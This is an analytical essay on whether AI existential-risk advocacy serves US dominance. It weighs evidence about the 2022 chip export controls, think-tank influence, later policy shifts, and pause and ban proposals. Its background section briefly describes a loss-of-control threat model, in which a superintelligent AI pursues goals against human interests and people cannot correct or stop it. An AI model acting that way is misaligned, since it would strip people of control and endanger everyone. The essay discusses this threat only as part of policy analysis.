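# Is existential-risk advocacy a strategy for American dominance in AI?

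## The claim, its versions and what would count as evidence

Existential-risk advocacy is public or political work to reduce the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically damage humanity's prospects. Campaigners, researchers, philanthropic funders and the heads of some AI companies do this work. Since at least 2023, critics have claimed that it is, in purpose or in effect, a strategy to make the United States the dominant AI power (the "dominance claim"). They have made this claim about American limits on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, and about the slowdown that American company leaders proposed in September 2026.

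### Background

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety gathered scientists and public figures behind a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI next to pandemics and nuclear war (Greminger 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). The fear behind much of this advocacy is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes.

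*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the view behind this fear the extinction doctrine. Its holders expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that the speed of human researchers no longer limits progress. They expect this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. If such a system pursues goals that clash with human interests, they think people will be too weak to take control back. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the same fast progress but think the builders will stay in control, and that whoever gets there first could disarm every rival with little effort. Because the two camps disagree about whether control will hold, the first has reason to worry about anyone building superintelligence, while the second has reason to worry about who builds it.

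Both kinds of worry lead to a focus on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mainly from advanced chips. Chips are physical goods, so a government can stop them at a border more easily than it can stop an idea. They are also scarce. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it presented its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The US government tries to limit Chinese compute through export controls, which are rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them.

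The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score matched one that an American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models. Other estimates are larger. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. AISI, its British counterpart, found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight model it had tested trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models lagged by seven months on average,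 with a range of four to 14.

The gap also changes abruptly with each release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored all but one of the leading American models on one widely used index when it launched in October 2026 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Three to eight months is a fair summary of the gap for 2026. That is short enough that American companies would lose their lead if they alone paused for a year and Chinese companies kept their pace.

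Much of the money for safety work comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Many of its members also hold some form of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future, which extinction would end, is a key moral priority. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, collects figures from the institutions' own disclosures. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Much of its money comes from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and another donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Some of the wealth that pays for warnings about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that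 build them, is therefore invested in one of those companies.

### Who makes the claim

On the American left, Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) tied the movement to the chip controls of October 2022. In China, the claim comes from officials and state media. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), Beijing sees the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. The state newspaper Global Times published a more careful version of the complaint in September 2026, citing Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University, who said that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

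Western technology critics make a similar charge against a different target. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies flooding the debate with possible future harms to the cigarette makers of the 1950s spreading doubt about a known one. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that company heads spoke of extinction just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attributes to Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff the related view that talk of an AI takeover draws attention away from the concentration of economic and computing power.

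These accusations are about company interests, so they support the dominance claim only if what helps American AI companies also helps American power. The Inquirer opinion piece *AI's greatest risk* comes close to stating this premise. It argues that the American emphasis on existential risk makes American technology giants both the source of the danger and indispensable partners. The premise is plausible for some policies and wrong for others. For example, a ban on chip exports reduces an American chip company's sales, whether or not it increases American power.

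### Three versions

People who make the dominance claim can mean at least three things by it, and evidence for one of them may count against another.

The bad-faith version is that advocates do not believe their own warnings and want American power. It is the most dramatic version and the hardest to find stated in full, because critics who make one of these accusations seldom make the other. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, a commentary from March 2025, attributed talk of an AI threat partly to American fear of losing technological leadership, but it was about the idea that Chinese AI is dangerous and did not discuss extinction. The bluntest denials of sincerity come from Americans who want the United States to win. In September 2026, as Zhou recounts, Donald Trump called the alarm about runaway AI a hoax. Days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the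 chip company Nvidia, had suggested a sales motive, that the panic over AI and cybersecurity was a way to create demand by "manufacturing a problem".

In the effects version, advocates are sincere, but their work mainly serves American power. Jacobin mostly fits this version. Its 2023 article describes longtermists as "motivated by fears" of advanced AI in the hands of authoritarian regimes, which concedes that the fears are real. Xin's remark about locking in advantages also fits, since a rule can lock in an advantage whether or not anyone intended it to.

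In the lead-for-safety version, advocates sincerely think that a lead for America, or for democracies, is the way to safety. They and their critics sometimes agree about the facts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended that democracies form an alliance to develop powerful AI before autocracies do. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* takes Amodei's fears seriously but rejects his remedy. It argues that a country's defensive measures look like aggression to its rival, which responds with similar measures, and that the resulting race makes a catastrophic war more likely. If that is right, the advocates have misjudged how to reduce the danger, but they need not have lied about it.

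### Why benefit does not show motive

Much of the case for the dominance claim consists of showing who gains. Lennard openly sets aside what the company heads "actually believe" and asks whom their talk suits. That is a fair way to argue about effects, but it doesn't establish motive, because one would expect roughly the same gain for the United States under all three versions. The strongest models are American, so many rules that keep others from catching up will favour American companies, whether the people who wrote them were frightened, cynical or both. The gain is a good reason to check the advocates' claims independently, but it is very weak evidence of what they believe.

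If gain proved bad faith, it would also discredit those who deny the danger. As Zhou points out, Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, $89 billion of it from data centres, when Huang accused others of inventing a problem.

There is some reason to doubt the bad-faith version in particular. Someone who only wanted American power could make an easier argument, one that doesn't depend on extinction risk. Trump did so in July 2026, when he said, in remarks that Greminger quotes, that America's goal "must be to dominate the future". Warnings about loss of control suit that purpose poorly, since they are also a reason to slow American companies. This is suggestive at best. A cynic could still use the warnings selectively, stressing them against Chinese developers and playing them down at home, and this would show only in the details of particular proposals.

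Even for the effects version, it isn't enough to show who benefited from a policy. One also has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while Washington kept tightening its chip controls. That trend alone cannot show whether the controls failed or kept China from catching up completely.

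### The opposite accusation

Existential-risk advocates also face the reverse charge. In December 2025 James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, published a commentary titled *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*. Erwin offers little evidence that they want this, beyond the movement's principle of helping all of humanity. He mostly argues that licences and oversight would slow American companies while Chinese companies such as Huawei carried on, and that China would end up setting the terms. He allows that effective altruists "may believe they're doing good". Erwin infers motive from effect, as some of the movement's critics on the left do when they make the opposite charge.

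The accusation came up again in the spring of 2026, when allies of the American technology industry attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting two Chinese scholars on a panel about the existential threat from AI (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*).

The two charges concern different policies, so they don't cancel out and leave the advocates neutral. Jacobin criticises export controls, which restrict China, and Erwin criticises licensing, which restricts American developers. Both could be right about the policy they criticise, and one person could favour both policies. The two accounts also share a donor, Moskovitz. Erwin names him as a key funder of the movement, and a later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China*, accuses a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy of steering the chip controls. As the two charges show,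 "existential-risk advocacy" covers proposals with opposite effects on the American lead, so a verdict on the whole movement drawn from one proposal is likely to be wrong about the others.

### Four tests

It therefore makes more sense to consider the proposals one at a time, starting with whom each one binds. Export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy. A unilateral American slowdown would bind only American developers. A joint limit binds all leading countries, and each can check that the others observe it. A ban on going beyond a level that only American companies have reached would apply to everyone on paper, but it would also preserve the American lead. Chinese critics have this kind of rule in mind when they speak of locking in advantages.

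Who bears the cost of a rule is a separate question from whom the rule names. When Washington bars a chip sale to China, the American seller loses revenue too. Erwin argues that licensing would burden small American firms and protect the largest ones, which would make it a transfer within the United States. Advocates are harder to accuse of bad faith when they back a rule that costs their own company or donors a lot of money. If the costs always fall on their competitors, the technology critics' complaint about company interests is stronger, with or without any link to American power.

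Another test is whether a proposal's backers accept limits on the United States. Someone who is confident that Beijing will refuse a joint limit risks nothing by offering one, so it also matters whether backers press Washington to negotiate, admit inspectors or move first. Refusing limits is ambiguous evidence too, because a person who sincerely fears a Chinese lead and a person who simply wants American power could both refuse, for reasons that look identical from outside.

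The most telling evidence is what advocates do when safety and American advantage conflict. Such conflicts are rarer than one might think, because a measure like a chip ban can appeal both to people who fear a Chinese lead and to people who want American primacy for its own sake. They matter most for judging the lead-for-safety version, which holds that a lead is worth having because the leader can use the extra months to test a system properly or hold it back. A lead of three to eight months leaves little time for that. Advocates who give up some of the lead when a system looks dangerous are doing what their stated belief requires. If they decide every time that it is the wrong moment to give any up, it becomes very hard to tell them apart from people who wanted the lead for its own sake.

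## The October 2022 chip export controls

The October 2022 chip controls are the earliest policy that critics cite as evidence that existential-risk advocacy is a strategy for American dominance in AI, and the one for which they can name the most people involved. Several officials who designed the controls had worked at a think tank supported by a large funder of AI safety work. Critics and defenders mostly agree about these connections but disagree about how much they explain the policy.

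### What the rules restricted, and how that slows AI

*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, describes restrictions on chips and the machines that make them. Sellers now needed a licence to send China the fastest AI chips, or computers containing them. The full rule, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), sets a "presumption of denial" for most applications, which means officials refuse unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to.

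Whether the bureau would approve exports of chipmaking machines to a factory in China depended on what the factory produced. Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips. A Chinese-owned factory could expect a refusal if it made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, working-memory chips at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. The bureau said it would consider foreign-owned factories case by case.

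The rules also applied outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need an American licence to supply a Chinese customer. American citizens and companies needed a licence to give any help to advanced Chinese chip factories.

Chip limits slow AI because developers train a large model by dividing the calculation among thousands of chips running in parallel. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on about 25,000 chips, and cites experts who expect training to need millions by 2030. A company with far fewer chips can still train a model, but it has to make the model smaller, wait longer or run fewer experiments first. Companies also need chips to serve customers, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026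 because it had too few.

A ban on chip sales alone would push China to make its own, so the limits on chipmaking machines matter at least as much. Tarun Chhabra, then senior director for technology at the National Security Council, explained the choice of target a week before the rules came out, in a conversation recorded in Brookings' *Global China* (2022). He saw no point in restricting something that China could copy quickly or buy from a firm in another country. Chipmaking machines take years of engineering to reproduce, and very few countries make them. Two of those countries, the Netherlands and Japan, had not yet agreed to join when the United States issued its rules, but both agreed to follow in January 2023.

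The controls could delay Chinese developers but not stop them, and the first version had a loophole. Nvidia soon designed two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, that fell just below the limits. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%.

### The reasons the government gave

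The bureau gave military and human-rights reasons for the controls. It said that China used advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. It did not limit the controls to sales to the army because, it said, China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian companies and the defence industry, so a seller often can't tell where a chip will end up.

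Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had gone further. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) recalled that the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He gave economic as well as military reasons. Chhabra, at Brookings, called the aim "absolute advantage".

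Neither the press release nor the rule's stated reasons mention loss of control or human extinction. Officials said openly that they wanted an American lead, so critics don't need to uncover a hidden motive to show that the controls served American power, but they do need to show that existential-risk advocates were responsible for the controls.

### What the critics' evidence shows

In May 2023, a Jacobin article by Jacob Davis argued that public documents showed longtermists were "key players" in the decision. By February 2024, Jacobin was making a stronger claim, that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, appeared to have "carefully directed" the controls. Claims about the safety movement's role can mean very different things. People with ties to the movement may only have been present when the government made the policy. Their ideas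 may have influenced its content. Or they may have been decisive, so that without them the rules would not exist or would look quite different.

One of Davis's documents is the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to study how AI could strengthen American security. The report advised the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in microelectronics. Davis dates it to 2019, but The Wire China places the recommendation in the commission's 2021 report. The commission did have influence, as its director of research, Chris McGuire, later worked on the controls in the Biden administration. It is weaker evidence about existential-risk advocates, because there is little reason to count its chair, the former Google head Eric Schmidt, as a longtermist. In *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a discussion of Davis's article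 among effective altruists, one participant replies that Schmidt sees AI much like the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its competitors. Sullivan also discarded the commission's target, because a lead of two generations was roughly the old policy that he called inadequate in his speech.

The CSET papers are better evidence of influence. Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Chhabra co-wrote CSET reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten their control over chips and chipmaking machines. Carrick Flynn, who had come from an Oxford institute that studied existential risk, wrote a 2020 paper for CSET recommending export controls for AI. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject. Even the effective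 altruist who wrote the most detailed rebuttal of Davis accepted that CSET had been "a major contributor".

Davis also cites testimony to Congress, which is weaker evidence. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, publicly urged controls on chipmaking machines in September 2020, and Khan did so in March 2021, both before the government adopted the policy. Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow and former Commerce official, testified in February 2023, four months after the rules came out, so his testimony can't have caused them. Wolf told Congress that the bureau had chosen its legal basis to avoid asking for public comments first. Davis treats this as inside knowledge, but the bureau had said nearly the same thing in the rule itself, where it cited the urgency of countering China as the reason for skipping that step.

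The posts these people held come closest to showing a decisive effect. By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and McGuire had all joined the administration. Several former officials described Chhabra to The Wire China as a key architect who brought the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State into line. So former CSET staff did much of the work on the controls. Many of these officials spoke anonymously, and people involved in a famous policy may overstate their own circle's role. But Allen's account and the earlier papers support the same conclusion.

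Working at CSET or the commission doesn't show that these five officials acted out of fear of extinction. The critics need separate evidence that each of them was an existential-risk advocate. Matheny has the clearest link to existential risk, which he researched at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Chhabra's explanation at Brookings was about technological leadership, secure supply chains and keeping American know-how from speeding up Chinese industry. McGuire spent a decade as a civil servant in the State Department, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

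Davis's argument from the wording of the rule fails for a similar reason. He says the rule's warnings about supercomputers and nuclear weapons could have come from a CSET paper. That may be true, but export controls have long been about weapons, and someone with no interest in longtermism would probably have written the same sentences.

Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, a large research organisation that Matheny later led. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes these links and discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. The CSET grants helped pay for an institution that shaped the controls, so they support a claim of indirect influence. The Horizon grants show only that fellows held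 policy jobs, since Transformer doesn't connect any of them to the drafting of the 2022 rules. RAND's role is hard to trace back that far. Matheny was at the White House for much of the time officials were preparing the controls, and the RAND work that Transformer describes is a draft behind Amodei's 2024 plan for an alliance of democracies.

### Rival explanations

Washington was already restricting Chinese technology companies before any of these officials joined the Biden administration. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. Sellers got round this by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. They also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to limit sales by ASML, which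 makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire told The Wire China that the commission's staff had noticed a chokepoint in the supply chain, and that the Trump administration "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools" to use it.

The military explanation has plenty of support outside the safety movement. Mastanduno (2025) discusses the controls in light of Cold War limits on technology, and quotes Sullivan's description of them as a high fence around a small yard, meaning a strict ban on a few technologies of military value that leaves ordinary trade alone. Military tension also affected the timing. After House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the sea around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this made steps already under way "all the more urgent". Nvidia was also about to begin full production of its H100 chip, and officials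 wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) puts more weight on economics. In its account, the first Trump administration redefined China's economic rise as a military threat in 2017, and Biden completed the shift by treating economic interest and national security as almost the same. The chip controls came two months after a law subsidising chip factories in the United States. Biden seems to have needed little persuading. He asked for narrow chip controls but told his staff to "go for the jugular" in the broader economic and technological competition with China, according to four people who knew of his instructions.

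Many people also wanted the controls for reasons other than AI safety. Both parties in Congress welcomed them, and Republicans asked for more. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China as an "America First" policy, so that the United States and its allies control advanced AI capacity.

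It is harder to say which concern came first for the officials themselves. Nobody has published a record of what Chhabra or Sullivan thought about China before they encountered arguments about AI catastrophe, and the two concerns may have grown together. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is very critical of the controls, describes such a mixture. It traces the idea of governing AI through compute to researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, including terrorists. It says that around 2021 and 2022 the idea came to focus on China and was combined with an interest in "chokepoint" technologies then fashionable in Washington, and that former CSET officials then heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking.

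Transformer adds that the controls were partly a response to the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and to the belief that whoever built it first would gain permanent dominance. It also reports that key officials became much more concerned about this after ChatGPT came out, a month after the rules. So that belief probably explains the later tightening better than the original decision.

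The Biden administration would probably have restricted Chinese chipmaking in some form without CSET, because the tools existed, the president wanted to press China, and Congress approved. If the safety movement's money had a decisive effect anywhere, it was probably on the ban on AI chips. The Trump-era measures mostly targeted named companies such as Huawei, whereas the 2022 rules covered a whole class of computing, whoever bought it. That change makes most sense to someone who already thinks that compute decides who leads in AI, as CSET and the commission had been arguing. "Key players" is therefore a fair description of people from CSET. "Carefully directed" goes beyond the evidence, because it leaves out the president, Sullivan, four departments and the precedents they inherited.

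The controls are also weak evidence of whether anyone who backed them was sincere. They restricted sales to Chinese buyers but did not limit American AI developers. Nvidia and American makers of chipmaking machines bore much of the cost, and they lobbied against the controls. AI companies that compete with Chinese developers lost little and may have gained, since chips that Nvidia can't sell to China are available to other customers.

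### Are export controls AI safety?

Some people in the safety movement count the controls as part of their work, and others think this is a mistake. Zilan Qian argued against the practice in *Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls "AI Safety"*. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a published reply that disputes the essay, summarises Qian as arguing that Americans who merge the two subjects damage the cause of AI safety in China and elsewhere. In this account, American researchers tell Chinese colleagues about their work on export controls and assume that they will approve, or even help. The Chinese colleagues take "safety" to mean holding their country back, and become warier of proposals on other risks. Qian explains why the Americans don't see this with a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head", which means that where people sit determines what they think.

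The reply sets out the reasoning that leads American researchers into this error: everyone wants to reduce existential risk, the spread of powerful AI raises that risk, and export controls slow the spread, so everyone should support export controls. According to the reply, this argument leaves out who keeps the technology. People can agree that few should have it and still disagree about whether those few should be the United States, the democracies, or the United States and China together. The reply concludes that the controls are both a safety measure and a political one with winners and losers, and that nobody should expect Chinese researchers to welcome them.

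The reply also argues that Washington can contain China while cooperating with it on safety. Different organisations can do the two jobs, with RAND working on controls, for example, while the testing group METR and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI build contacts. Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to fear a disaster and don't need Western help to take precautions. The reply compares this with nuclear policy, where countries try to stop the spread of weapons while working together on the safety of power stations and waste.

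The nuclear comparison is limited because the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons also commits the states that have them to pursue disarmament, while the chip controls impose no obligation on American developers. The controls could reduce the risk of losing control of AI in two ways. They could keep a second group of developers from reaching a dangerous level, but that does little good if American companies get there first and lose control themselves. They could also give the leading developers enough of a margin to slow down when a system looks dangerous, but this helps only if those developers use it, and nothing in the 2022 rules would make them do so.

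The controls' harm to cooperation is real but hard to measure. The Cairo Review argues that they block any worldwide agreement on safety, and that they could make a war over Taiwan more likely if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to a decisive advantage. It also reports that China presented a new network of AI safety organisations in Paris in February 2025, more than two years after the controls began, so cooperation was still possible. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference in July 2025 complained about Washington's new AI plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". The participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who argued for safety rules. This is one person's remark about the language of dominance, not the chip controls, but it describes the harm that Qian warns of.

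The reply concedes more than its title suggests. Its author doubts that there was yet a safety reason to limit Chinese frontier models, since the models of the time seemed well below a dangerous level. The author instead proposes that the United States stop selling chips to China but give Chinese companies broad access to computing power over the internet, and monitor it for dangerous uses. This would let China benefit from AI while leaving Washington able to cut off a dangerous project. The proposal shows what chip policy might look like if safety were the main aim, which makes it a useful comparison for what the government has since done.

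### From tighter rules to sales and back

For two years the rules only became stricter. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800 and extended the controls to the foreign facilities of companies headquartered in China. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip about as good as the A800, but the other departments and the White House refused. In December 2024 officials added limits on the fast memory that AI chips need and on more chipmaking machines. That month Raimondo called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". In January 2025 the Biden administration made its last change, a licensing system for AI chips worldwide, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

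Donald Trump's second administration at first continued to tighten the controls. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The H20 is more useful for running finished models than for training them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang then lobbied the president in person, and by August the administration had reversed the ban in return for 15% of the revenue. Huang argued that America does better if China depends on American chips than if it has none. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, put this more crudely, saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. The remark angered officials in Beijing, who told companies not to buy the chips.

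Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the H20 decision endangered America's "economic and military edge" in AI. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, said the decision would help China get by until it could make such chips itself. In December 2025 Trump announced licences for the H200, a more powerful chip. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told the New York Times. Some safety advocates and Anthropic also opposed looser controls, so the coalition of 2022 largely held together. The former officials still based their case on American power. Sullivan had told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America "should never surrender".

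Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argued that the objections to the H200 decision made sense only if superintelligence was close. Otherwise, it said, strict controls might not work and would still shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. As evidence it cited a plateau in AI progress, a judgement that the models of 2026 have made out of date. It also overlooks objections unrelated to superintelligence. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, worries about China's military use of AI and thinks Washington relaxed its policy because Chinese limits on rare-earth exports had frightened it.

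Not everyone in the safety movement opposed the H200 sales. alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that many people with good judgement thought the decision very bad for humanity, but found that their arguments "just don't make sense". A movement that wanted American dominance above all would presumably have been less divided over the sales.

Whether the controls have worked is still disputed. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that they bought time but argues that they also pushed Chinese companies to build an industry that no longer depends on the West. Phenomenal World poses a dilemma about R1, the model with which the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025. If DeepSeek trained it without banned chips, China doesn't need them, and if DeepSeek used smuggled ones, the ban can't be enforced. Neither possibility proves that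 the controls failed, because a ban that smugglers sometimes evade can still make chips scarcer and more expensive, and one strong model doesn't show how many more DeepSeek would have produced with an unrestricted supply. McGuire sees signs that the controls are working.

In 2026 Washington began tightening the controls again while still allowing some sales. Feith writes in *AI American Dream* that the official position is to ban exports of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but that policy and enforcement have drifted from it. By June the administration had also restricted Chinese companies operating outside mainland China, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America's Chips War With China*.

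The US government also briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, reportedly because Mythos made hacking easier. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* argues that the danger was overstated and that the episode damaged America's reputation as a supplier. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the move as legally novel because officials applied rules written for the transfer of a particular item to a service that anyone can access from anywhere. Unlike the chip controls, this measure directly burdened a leading American developer to prevent harm.

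The earlier rules stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but let them rent those chips in data centres abroad, as American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* explains. Since 19 November 2026, the newest rule has required exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that go to data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* had favoured leaving this route open and monitoring it. The government could still do this by allowing rentals on condition that the data centre reports dangerous work. If it mostly refuses licences, it will have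 chosen a larger lead over a chance to see what Chinese developers are doing.

Congress wants to go further than the administration. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of export-control bills. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes another measure then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop buyers from smuggling or diverting American chips to China. Chatham House doubts that controls alone can prevent China from developing advanced AI. Lawmakers have also proposed a Remote Access Security Act, which would write into law limits on renting chips, and a bill that would give the Commerce Department clear authority over exports of AI systems themselves. On 3 December 2026 the Washington Sun reported that members of Congress were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill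 and were seeking Trump's approval.

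## Calls to stop in every country, from the 2023 pause letter to the treaty proposals

The chip controls limited what Chinese companies could buy and left American developers free to build. Since 2023, some of the best-known groups in existential-risk advocacy have asked for a halt that would apply equally to American companies, which build the strongest models and so would have the most work to stop.

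### The pause letter and the worldwide halt

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They could still use and improve existing systems. By August 2026 the letter had 31,810 signatures. One was from Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute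 (MIRI), a research group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

The letter names no country, but in practice its demand applied to a handful of laboratories, nearly all of them American. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* estimates that Chinese language models were then one to three years behind, so a Chinese company could probably have trained at full speed for six months without reaching the limit. The institute also wanted the laboratories to stop immediately, without waiting for a treaty, but none of the leading ones did.

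Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, refused to sign the pause letter because he thought its demands were too modest. In a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and set a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use for training, then lower it as methods improved. He argued that countries should be willing to bomb a large cluster built by a country outside the agreement, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

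Refusing to exempt governments matters a good deal for the dominance claim. A ban on companies alone would leave the Pentagon free to train its own systems, and Beijing would have every reason to suspect that it was doing so. Yudkowsky wrote that if the United States acted first, China had to be able to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. He expected a superintelligence to kill Americans and Chinese people alike, whoever built it, and anyone who believes that has no reason to want an American lead.

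### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a much shorter text calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Almost 65,000 people signed that month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, and by August 2026 134,015 had signed.

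The signatories are an unusually mixed group. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, mentions the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral and former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. At least two prominent Chinese scientists also signed. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* identifies them as Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at Tsinghua. In October 2023, Yao and Zhang had convened a meeting in England with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI's *Prominent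 AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) records that scientists at the meeting from China, the United States and other countries agreed to call for joint action against unacceptable risks from AI.

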